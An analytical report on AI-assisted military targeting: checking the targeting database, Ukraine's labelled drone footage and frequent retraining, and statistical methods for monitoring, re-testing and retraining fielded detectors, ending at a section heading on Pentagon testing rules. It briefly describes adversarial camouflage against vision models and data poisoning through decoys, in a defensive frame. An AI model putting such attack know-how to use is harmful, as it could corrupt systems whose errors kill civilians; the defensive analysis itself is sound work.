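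An independent cross-check compares the record with a source that does not depend on it. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Testers could measure how well the check performs on a list of known schools, hospitals and military sites. Suppose 65 of 13,000 proposed targets are civilian, and the check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 705 sites, and about 58 of those, or one in 12, would be civilian.

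A false alarm from this check would take an analyst perhaps half an hour to review, whereas low precision in a system like SKYNET could put many innocent people under suspicion. Reviewing all 705 flagged sites would take about 350 hours, compared with 6,500 for the full list. The check would still miss six or seven civilian sites, so it could not replace vetting.

Two checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of civilian sites and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both, but if both rely on the same old record, they may miss the same 10%. A language model that summarises the target database is therefore not an independent check on it. Public maps can also be incomplete, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A mismatch between a map and the database is a reason to look again, and a person would still have to decide what the building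 is.

### Replacing the database

The US military's targeting relies on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the agency did not address them directly and referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

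A new database will not correct old mistakes by itself. If engineers copy a wrong classification from MIDB into MARS, the school will still be listed as a base, and the record may look newer. The main benefit would come from connecting MARS to the other systems and rechecking old entries as they are transferred.

After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The argument for automated checking is good. People missed several chances to correct the Minab record, while software can compare every entry with new images and maps whenever they arrive.

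One objection is that better checks may allow more strikes. Semafor warned that automation makes more strikes possible and could, at worst, produce deadly errors at scale. If better checks halved the share of wrongly chosen targets from 1% to 0.5%, but the military struck 3,000 sites instead of 1,000, the number of wrong strikes would rise from 10 to 15. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the systems' main use now is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

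People who can judge what the software finds are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

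The CNN account is the strongest evidence against relying on more automation alone. If officials ignored the warnings already in the platform, they could ignore additional ones too. A stricter design would block a target from moving forward until a named person had compared it with a recent image, and would record every exception. Commanders in a hurry might still approve exceptions too freely, but auditors could count them and recheck a random sample of the sites.

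## Ukraine's battlefield data and frequent retraining

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the claim that armed forces lack data. Its drone crews have filmed the war since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its defence ministry now holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Developers retrain recognition models on new footage as the fighting changes. But many frames show the same scene, and Russian forces keep changing what their vehicles look like, so developers still lack enough varied and recent examples.

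### What Ukraine has collected

The best-known archive began as a by-product of OCHI, a system that a Ukrainian non-profit built in 2022 to show commanders the video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. The team later realised that the video could be a useful record of the war and began to store it. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that by December 2024 the system covered more than 15,000 crews, had collected two million hours of video and was adding five or six terabytes a day (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). He said that an AI trained on that much video would become "something supernatural".

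A detector can't learn to identify vehicles in video until someone has labelled them. The main labelled collection belongs to Avengers, a separate government team that works on DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map of the battlefield. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gives the figure of 5 million labelled frames. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's two million hours of video would contain about 216 billion frames, roughly 43,000 times as many. If each frame took a minute to label, 5 million would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

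DELTA also records strikes, with more than 6,600 targets hit a day, according to a headline on the ministry's website. Operators log destroyed vehicles as well as intact ones. Maven's developers lacked such examples in 2022, when their algorithms could not tell a working tank from a wreck.

### Recognition at the front

Operators do this logging in VEZHA, DELTA's video-streaming system, where several people can watch the same drone feed and link what they see to the map. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that people still did most of the analysis. Software helped by ranking the feeds by how much was happening in them. Another tool, Griselda, transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian communications. Its founder estimates it removes 99% of the human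 labour.

The ministry states that software trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry published no test method or false alarm rate with this figure. Even one false alarm per stream would add up to more than 100,000 a month. The 70% is probably a share of known targets, since targets that nobody found can't be counted.

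Hunder cites an older official figure that Avengers spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This figure counts detections without measuring their accuracy, and it might include the same tank several times if three drones film it on three days.

### Access for companies and allies

Ukraine opened its data to outside developers in stages. Early in 2026 it launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform built on Palantir's software, where vetted Ukrainian companies can train and test models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the platform's first datasets as visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Russia's Shahed attack drones. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

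In March the cabinet adopted a resolution that also lets foreign partners train models on battlefield data, as the ministry announced in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. In April Germany reached an agreement on data from DELTA, and in August Britain became the first foreign partner of the Avengers Labs platform (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding, but it mentions joint assurance, meaning shared work to check that systems are reliable. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

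Under these agreements, developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform instead of receiving a copy of the archive, according to United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that British companies cannot download the dataset, and that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reported that allies get "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, but the ministry's description of training without direct access to sensitive databases is more reliable. Ritters's figure is also probably out of date, because it matches OCHI's total from 18 months earlier.

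The delay protects soldiers but makes models somewhat less accurate. With a two-month delay, for example, an ally's newest model would be trained on vehicles as they looked two months earlier.

### From new footage to a new model

In 2022 the Avengers team labelled video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained its first models to track Russian columns. The models soon became less useful because Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along most of these roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and size of the objects varied much more.

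CSIS reports that the team then built a process in which volunteers, private companies and ministry staff label footage under common rules that cover details such as resolution and season. A developer selects the part of the dataset that suits the job, such as footage from drones with a similar camera and altitude, and trains a small model on it. The team found that small specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than one large model. The small models also run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

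Developers then test the model on separate validation images, including tanks in other colours, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. These test the model better than a random sample of ordinary footage, which might contain few such cases. The finished model can analyse live video in VEZHA or run on a drone's own computer. New footage goes back to the labellers.

Specialisation quickly reduces the usable data. If a developer needs frames of artillery, in winter, from one type of drone, and each condition cuts the number of frames to a tenth, only 5,000 of the 5 million would be left.

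Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, has the best-documented update time. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings. After training the model, the team updates every station remotely. CSIS reports that engineers also retrain image models frequently, but does not say how long each update takes. CSIS puts Zvook's false positive rate at 1.6%. If this means the share of harmless sounds that set off an alarm, a station that analysed 1,000 such sounds a day would raise about 16 false alarms daily.

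### How much repeated frames add

Two frames from the same flight often show the same vehicle on the same ground. Statisticians account for this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would estimate an average with the same precision.

Suppose n frames come from flights with m frames each, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two frames from one flight. If r is 0, success on one frame says nothing about the next. If r is 1, the model gets either every frame of a flight right or every frame wrong. With independent frames, the variance of the measured accuracy would be σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Correlation within flights multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r, so the effective sample size is

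$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The ministry says the labelled frames come from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If there were 50,000 flights with 100 frames each, and the correlation r between frames from the same flight were 0.5, the 5 million frames would carry as much information as 5,000,000/50.5, or about 99,000, independent ones. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

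| Labelled frames | Flights | r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50,000 | 0.1 | 459,000 |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 0.5 | 99,000 |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 0.5 | 99,500 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.5 | 198,000 |

When r is 0.5, labelling twice as many frames from the same flights adds almost nothing, while doubling the number of flights doubles the effective sample. A labelling team should therefore take a few frames from each of many flights.

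A sample of 99,000 is still large, so this matters mostly for narrow categories. If the 5,000 frames of artillery in winter came from 50 flights, they would count as about 99 independent frames. The margin of error around a measured accuracy of 90% would then be about 6 points, compared with 1 point for 5,000 independent frames.

The formula is exact for measuring an average but only approximate for training, where extra views of one vehicle from new angles can still help. All frames from one flight should go into the same set, either training or test, to avoid data leakage.

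### Stripes, decoys and jamming

Russian military trucks with zebra-like stripes had appeared by July 2026, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that the paint makes a vehicle look unlike the images a drone's model trained on. This is a deliberate covariate shift. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and developers would have to retrain the model again.

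The side painting new patterns has an advantage in this cycle, because developers can't collect images of a pattern until it appears. If the pattern changed every 30 days and each update took 10 days, the model would be out of date a third of the time. However, stripes that confuse a model won't necessarily fool a person watching the same video.

Decoys can also cause labelling errors. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys, but also says that decoys confuse both algorithms and human operators, and gives no error rate for either. If a labeller marks an inflatable tank as real, the model learns to make the same mistake, and a test that uses the same wrong label won't reveal it.

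Jamming disrupts the data feeds from drones, so a model trained on clean recordings may have to work with damaged images. Seasonal changes can also make images differ from the training data. The labelling rules cover seasonal variation, so a developer can at least see whether winter examples are missing.

### What the footage leaves out

A drone archive contains the footage that crews chose to film and someone then saved. Well-hidden vehicles are under-represented because crews often fly past them. In VEZHA, feeds over fairly empty fields get lower priority. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but if labellers follow the same priorities, the dataset will have too little footage of empty ground to measure false alarms properly.

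Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles stand in the open and 40 are hidden. Crews find 90% of the open vehicles and 20% of the hidden ones, so the archive contains 54 open vehicles and 8 hidden ones. A model that recognises 80% of open vehicles and 30% of hidden ones would score about 74% on this archive but recognise only 60% of all 100 vehicles.

Collecting more footage in the same way would not narrow the gap. The Avengers validation images of camouflaged tanks help, but they too show only tanks that somebody found. Ground troops who capture or inspect hidden positions could supply some of the missing cases.

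### Use in another war

Companies and governments that want the data expect it to be useful well beyond Ukraine. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, began offering approved customers in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from the war. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that customers get "every weather condition, every terrain type". That claim is too strong, since Ukraine has no jungle and most of the fighting is on land. Kant also has an interest in selling the footage and did not disclose where it came from.

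The British government is similarly optimistic. One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) says the system will soon protect a British defence site and could later protect airports, prisons and railways. The first site should be a useful test because the operators can count false alarms in British conditions before installing the system elsewhere.

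The reasons for doubt come mainly from experience with other systems. Maven's detectors were far less accurate in the Philippines and Ukraine than in Afghanistan. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, vision models often rely on very specific features to recognise an object, which makes them brittle when those features change. Skydio's X2 drone is a less direct example, because the problem was its radio link rather than image recognition. The American company had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan where there was little jamming, and it struggled against Russian jamming in 2022.

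How well the data transfers will probably depend on how similar the next war is. A model trained in Ukraine has a good chance of recognising the same Russian vehicles on similar farmland in eastern Europe, or a Shahed drone against another country's sky. A naval war in the Pacific would be much harder for it. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets as target types for Avengers Labs, but does not mention ships. A detector needs examples of both frigates and destroyers to learn to tell them apart, and waves, glare and long viewing distances would be largely new to one trained in Ukraine.

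The Ukrainian frames might still help as pretraining. In Inkawhich's radar experiments, pretraining on images from other collections helped only when labelled examples were very scarce. A navy could test this for ships by pretraining one detector on Ukrainian footage and another on ordinary photographs, training both on the same few hundred local images, and comparing their scores on ships from later voyages. If the scores were about the same, the navy's money would be better spent on filming ships.

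## Monitoring, re-testing and retraining a model in service

Frequent retraining, as in Ukraine, helps only if developers can tell when a model has got worse and whether its replacement is better. Continual validation means repeatedly checking a fielded model against new, correctly labelled cases, with rules for restricting, retraining or withdrawing it. Armed forces have published little about how they do this, so the most detailed evidence comes from medicine and computing experiments.

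A hypothetical detector illustrates the steps. It marks armoured vehicles in drone images for analysts to review, and its developers expect it to be right about 90% of images. A force's official testing rules determine how many of the steps it must carry out.

### Permitted conditions and separate tests

Before testing begins, the force writes down the conditions in which analysts may use the detector. These might be two types of camera, three kinds of weather (clear, cloudy and snowy), two regions and four types of vehicle. The list should also state the detector's purpose, for example to draw an analyst's attention to an image but not to confirm a target. The force will need to revise it regularly, because seasons and missions change and sensors wear out. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the manual for a software library that works with the Pentagon's AI test tools, calls such changes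 "a planning assumption" for systems with long service lives.

A model could score 90% overall and still fail in snow, so testers need a score for each condition. The four lists of cameras, weather, regions and vehicles make 48 combinations, and 200 images of each would come to 9,600. Testers could instead choose 800 images so that each item on each list appears in at least 200 of them. That would reveal a general weakness in snow, but it leaves only about 17 images for any one combination. Testers can add images for the combinations they expect to be hardest.

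Testing a detector under many conditions also produces some failures by chance. If a sound detector had a 5% chance of failing each of 48 tests, it would fail two or three on average. A condition under which the detector fails should stay off the permitted list until the detector passes on new images.

### A silent trial beside analysts

In a silent trial, also known as shadow mode, the model processes live data but its users don't see the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients in 2020. For these patients, the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

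The new patients were younger and more often had blockages on the right side. Adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85 without any retraining.

A military detector could fail in the same way if a software update changed how drones compress their video. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, recommend separating changes in the population from faults in the data supply. This generally improved estimates of a model's current performance and of how much a repair would help in their experiments with simulated faults. Major Christopher Clark, the AI lead at the Marine Corps Service Data Office, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight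 ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026) that prototypes often train on clean, well-organised synthetic data and then work poorly on real data, which are messy and keep changing.

Analysts' answers are a convenient check on the detector in a silent trial, but they aren't always right. Suppose the detector is right on 90% of images and the analysts on 84%, the figure Bloomberg published for analysts in its comparison with Maven. If the question is yes/no and their errors are independent, the two would agree on about 77% of images. A third person has to settle the disagreements and should also check some of the agreements, since both may miss the same hidden vehicle.

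A silent trial can't show how analysts will behave once they see the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes a similar limit in medicine, where a silent trial can measure diagnostic performance but cannot directly establish how much work the model saves. The next step is therefore a limited release to one or two units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full release only after the developers have tested monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous version). *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds that rollback may have to include the data processing as well as the model. At the Toronto hospital, restoring an older model would not have helped while the images still arrived in the wrong format.

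### Drift detection on the inputs

After release, software can compare incoming images with the test images without knowing what either set shows. One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single measurement, such as average brightness. Let $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the share of test images with brightness x or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share for new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

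$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|.$$

With n old and m new images, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate goes off when D exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

For 1,000 images in each set, that threshold is 0.061. If brightness follows a bell curve and snow raises it by half a standard deviation, D will be about 0.20, well above the threshold. The formula assumes the images are independent of each other, so using many frames from one flight would cause extra false alarms. DataEval includes this test, and its manual advises monitoring all new data from the day an organisation approves a model for use.

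The test can easily miss a fall in accuracy. Suppose a new enemy vehicle appears in 5% of images and the detector always gets it wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, but a change in 5% of the images can't move D by more than 0.05, which is below the threshold. A brightness test also won't detect new camouflage that leaves average brightness unchanged, or a concept shift, such as when civilian pickups start carrying ammunition.

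Drift alarms can also go off when accuracy has not fallen. With 10,000 images in each set, the threshold falls to 0.019, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would set off the alarm even if it had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy can even rise after a large shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports that, in a test on US census data, a model developed on men's records predicted income 9.5 percentage points more accurately for women.

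Other methods monitor the model's behaviour instead of the images. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a network that can produce many slightly different versions of each prediction. They measured how much these versions disagreed with the main prediction on familiar data, and raised an alarm when disagreement on new data was unusually high. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. The method would probably not help with a convincing inflatable tank, since all the versions might agree on the wrong answer.

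*Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* describes a method for the US Army Research Laboratory's detectors that uses human input to alert users to drift and support retraining. A drift alarm is a good reason to look at some of the new images, but measuring accuracy requires correct labels.

### Audit samples when the truth is late or missing

An audit sample is a random selection of cases that people label carefully without seeing the model's answers. It must include images in which the detector found nothing, or it will never reveal a missed vehicle. Such misses are hard to find by chance. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a vehicle and the detector misses ten, a random sample of 200 unmarked images would contain about 0.2 missed vehicles on average. A force could add images of its own vehicles at known positions, although those vehicles may be easier to find than an enemy's hidden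 ones.

In war, it often takes a long time to learn whether a model's output was correct. If reviewers select ten cases a day and ground reports take 30 days to confirm them, a sample of 200 takes 50 days to complete. Some delays are much longer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial of a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. It took until August 2023 to learn that 22 of the people on the September 2022 list had used homelessness services.

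Sometimes the correct answer becomes known for only some cases, and these may be the easy ones. Suppose 60% of images are taken in clear weather, where the detector is right 94% of the time, and 40% in cloud, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 84.4%. If later photographs reveal the correct answer for 80% of the clear cases but only 20% of the cloudy ones, accuracy on those cases will be 90.6%, and the detector will seem to meet its target. Calculating accuracy separately for each kind of weather, then weighting the results by each kind's share of all images, brings the figure back to 84.4%.

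In other cases, reviewers never learn whether the detector was right, because the vehicle drove away or a strike destroyed the evidence. They should report these cases as unknown. If reviewers can settle 150 of 200 cases and the detector was right on 135 of them, its accuracy is 90% on the settled cases. Its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on the other 50.

### Setting an accuracy alarm

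Suppose reviewers check n cases and want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm while the detector is still 90% accurate. The alarm should go off when measured accuracy falls below about

$$0.90-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{n}}.$$

The lowest 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The test is one-sided because it only needs to raise an alarm when the detector does worse than expected.

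| Checked cases | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a drop to 85% | Chance of detecting a drop to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.0% | 35% | 70% |
| 100 | 85.1% | 51% | 90% |
| 200 | 86.5% | 73% | 99% |
| 800 | 88.3% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

The alarm almost always detects a drop to 80% when it has 200 cases, but misses the same drop about 30% of the time when it has 50. A force that splits 200 cases evenly among four conditions has only 50 for each, so it could easily miss a serious failure in one of them, such as snow.

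Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound detector, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. After a first alarm, reviewers can draw a second sample while analysts treat the detector with more caution. Alternatively, statisticians can set stricter limits that control the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of service.

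Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use limits of this kind and also get more information from each label. A second model labels many unchecked cases, and a few true labels show how far off its answers are. Suppose the second model's labels put the vehicle detector's accuracy at 88% on 3,000 unchecked images. On 200 images that people have checked, its labels give 90%, but the true figure is 84%. The second model therefore overestimates accuracy by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 82%. If the second model is wrong about the detector's answer on 10% of images, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with 5.2 from the 200 true labels alone.

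The gain in their experiments was similarly modest. They added increasing noise to ordinary photographs and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled photographs at each step. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels raised it at about step 800. A method without any labels never raised it, which is good evidence for collecting at least some true labels.

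The delays are long partly because the method averages errors over the model's whole period of service. If a detector is 90% accurate for 600 cases and then falls to 80%, its average accuracy after another 200 cases is still 87.5%. A force that needs quick warnings should also test the most recent cases separately.

### Hazards of retraining

Once an alarm goes off and the data supply is in order, developers can retrain the detector on recent images. Automated systems can fetch the data, train a new version and test it, with a person approving important changes. The new version can still be worse than the old one in several ways, and some remedies have stronger experimental support than others.

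Retraining a neural network can make it worse at tasks it used to do well, because training adjusts it to reduce errors on the examples it receives. A network retrained only on examples from snow, for instance, may become less accurate in the desert. The usual remedy is to mix old and new examples and to keep testing on the old conditions. Kwong and colleagues retrained their model on the original cases plus those from the first silent trial. In a second silent trial, with 202 patients, its AUC was 0.91 to 0.92.

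This supports mixing the data but doesn't show that the model could still do everything it did before. Four makes of ultrasound machine supplied 96 of the original cases, but only one case in the second trial came from any of those makes. The model could have become worse on those machines without anyone noticing. A military team should therefore keep some desert images for testing even after its unit moves to a snowy region.

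Developers can also overfit to a test set by using it repeatedly to choose between new versions of a model, so the final test needs fresh cases. The Toronto team had tried several fixes on the 523 kidney cases from its first silent trial, so it needed the 711 new cases from the second to confirm the result. The score rose on the new cases, which suggests that the fixes worked, though the extra training data probably helped too.

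Bad labels are a third hazard, especially when they come from the model. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 detections, 100 of them wrong, and hurried analysts reject only half of the wrong ones. If the developers retrain on the other 950, about 5% of the new labels will be wrong, all of them mistakes the detector already makes. Developers should keep unchecked detections out of the training set and have people label a random sample independently.

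Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their method in which the monitored model labelled its own cases. With a few true labels to correct the model, this version raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone. This shows self-generated labels can help with monitoring, but it does not show that they are safe for training.

An enemy may also corrupt the labels deliberately, which security specialists call data poisoning. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for NATO commanders, lists it among the main threats to machine-learning systems. An army that knew its opponent retrained every week could park decoys where drones would film them. Developers can set each new batch of images aside, train one version of the model with it and one without, and compare the two on a trusted test set that few people can alter. This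 should reveal crude poisoning, but it would miss an attack that affects only a kind of vehicle absent from the trusted set. Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include an enemy who poisoned the data, so they provide no evidence about this remedy.

Finally, a new version can be better on average and worse in one condition, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Share of images | Old version | New version |
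|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, day | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| Farmland, day | 30% | 90% | 93% |
| Snow, day | 10% | 88% | 91% |
| Night | 10% | 84% | 72% |
| Overall | 100% | 90.2% | 91.7% |

In Shaya's radar experiment, steep-angle images of 30 vehicle types reduced accuracy on ten others. The remedy is to require a new version of the model to pass in every important condition. If the new version fails at night, analysts can keep the old one for night work.

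Running both versions on the same images makes a difference between them easier to detect. On 200 night images, for example, the old version might be right and the new one wrong on 30, and the new one right and the old one wrong on 6. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The Toronto team checked its final model separately on three makes of machine. On each make, the model identified at least 96% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 53% to 58% of the others. Those checks would have exposed a large failure on any one of the three.

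### Restriction and withdrawal

Chochtoulas and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the results that will trigger a review. When accuracy falls below the agreed level, the commander can accept the risk, order a new version or switch to another method. For the vehicle detector, the rules might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Images have changed but audited accuracy has not | Check extra cases from the changed conditions |
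| Accuracy is below the alarm threshold in snow | Stop using the detector in snow and check the data supply |
| Accuracy is below the threshold in several conditions | Return to the previous version if it passes, or withdraw the detector |
| Too few cases have known answers | Treat the condition as untested |

The last rule prevents a shortage of evidence from counting as a pass. Accepting the risk can be reasonable if the detector only helps analysts search and they would otherwise have to search without it. The same accuracy could be unacceptable if people have begun to treat the detector's marks as confirmed targets.

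### Probasco's proposals for units

A detector that works well can still do harm if a unit uses it carelessly. Probasco and colleagues make five proposals about people rather than software. Commanders should set criteria for when and where a unit may use a system, and should be able to reverse the decision to allow it, much as they already adjust rules of engagement. Operators should train and, if their work involves lethal decisions, pass examinations for a formal qualification. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already runs a programme to certify users.

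Their third proposal is to certify the unit as a whole, frequently if not continuously, because the environment keeps changing. Staff turnover and software updates are also reasons to repeat the certification. Examiners could hide 40 wrong detections in an exercise and count how many the unit rejects. If it rejected 30, its estimated rejection rate would be 75%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a unit that accepts nearly everything, but not to rank two similar units.

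Each unit would also have an AI safety officer, and all units would record incidents and harms. A later version of the proposals from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this person a Responsible AI Officer. It also recommends preparing forces to adjust software settings as conditions and the acceptable level of risk change. Any new setting, such as a different confidence threshold for the vehicle detector, needs its own test.

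Incident records are most useful if they include the software version, the conditions, the model's output, the analyst's decision and what later proved true. They also have to reach someone who can correct the fault, which the 2019 note about the school in Minab did not. Probasco and colleagues suggest publishing some reports so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes. In 2024 the Pentagon was still developing its process for recording such incidents.

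### The 2025 assurance framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from the Pentagon's AI office, proposes a way to organise the evidence. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system operating within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks.

In the first of three phases, developers describe the system and its permitted uses, state the claims they must prove, and plan how to monitor it in service. In the second, they test and improve it until the people responsible accept an "assurance case", a structured argument backed by evidence. For the vehicle detector, one claim might be that it is at least 90% accurate in snow, and the evidence would be the test images, scores and margins of error.

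The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service. The system's managers monitor its performance, watch for drift, collect operators' feedback, control changes such as retraining, and investigate incidents. They reassess the system regularly, after major changes, and when they identify new risks. The initial approval therefore remains valid only while this work continues, which suits a detector whose surroundings keep changing.

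The framework sets no pass marks, test methods or division of responsibilities. It can therefore cover many kinds of system, but a developer could follow every step and still use a sample too small to detect a serious fall in accuracy. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use requires more detail. Probasco and colleagues provide some of that detail by proposing duties for commanders, operators and a safety officer. A program would still have to choose its own sample sizes and alarm thresholds.

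### Cost, secrecy, speed and missing labels

The staff time needed for these checks is manageable for a major system. If two people each spend 15 minutes on a case, checking 200 cases a month takes 100 hours, well over half of one analyst's working time. Checking 200 in each of four conditions would occupy two or three analysts. A force with 50 small tools wouldn't have enough analysts to do this for all of them, so it should concentrate on those whose errors could kill people and use smaller samples or simple drift tests for the rest.

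Secrecy is a harder problem. Chochtoulas and colleagues warn that limits on sharing mission data with companies and allies can hinder training, and the same limits affect testing. One solution is to bring the model to the data, as Ukraine does. An enemy could also use published accuracy scores for each condition to decide when to move its vehicles. That is a good reason to keep some scores secret, but not to withhold them from a cleared independent team. Some tools can also undergo outside review. According to GovCIO Media & Research, the Food and Drug Administration cleared Appraise-HRI, a US military app that estimates a casualty's risk of severe bleeding.

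Defence contractors at the same event described pressure to deliver AI quickly and said that good practice for validating it was still developing. Kapusta and colleagues argue that clear requirements will speed up approval, but they give no example of a program that became faster. Checking can be quick, since ten analysts could divide up 200 images and finish in five hours at 15 minutes per image, but waiting to learn what the images actually showed takes longer. A small test can be enough when the old model has clearly failed. If the old version is right on 30% of 50 images and the new one on 60% of another 50, the 30-point improvement has a margin of error of about 19 points. A commander could reasonably release the new version for limited use and continue testing.

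There is also little proof that organisations can keep up this work for years. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical research, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Medicine has no settled standard even for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found huge variation in how teams run these trials and measure success.

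The lack of labels is the most serious objection, and it affects some tools far more than others. People can often confirm a vehicle from a closer photograph, so an accuracy alarm is realistic for a vehicle detector. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group takes independent intelligence that may not exist. At about 2.6 new civil wars a year, it would take 19 years to collect 50 outbreaks for testing a forecasting model, and the causes of war might change in that time. For most battle plans, nobody will learn whether a rejected alternative would have worked better. Users of such tools can still record each recommendation before events unfold and check the information that went into it, but they can't rely on an alarm to detect a fall in accuracy.

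## Official testing rules and the offices that apply them

The Pentagon has had binding rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems since December 2024. They cover a good deal of decision support software, but not generative AI. Less than six months after the rules took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order that cut the independent office overseeing operational testing from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By September 2025 the number had risen only to 45.

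### What the 2024 manual covers

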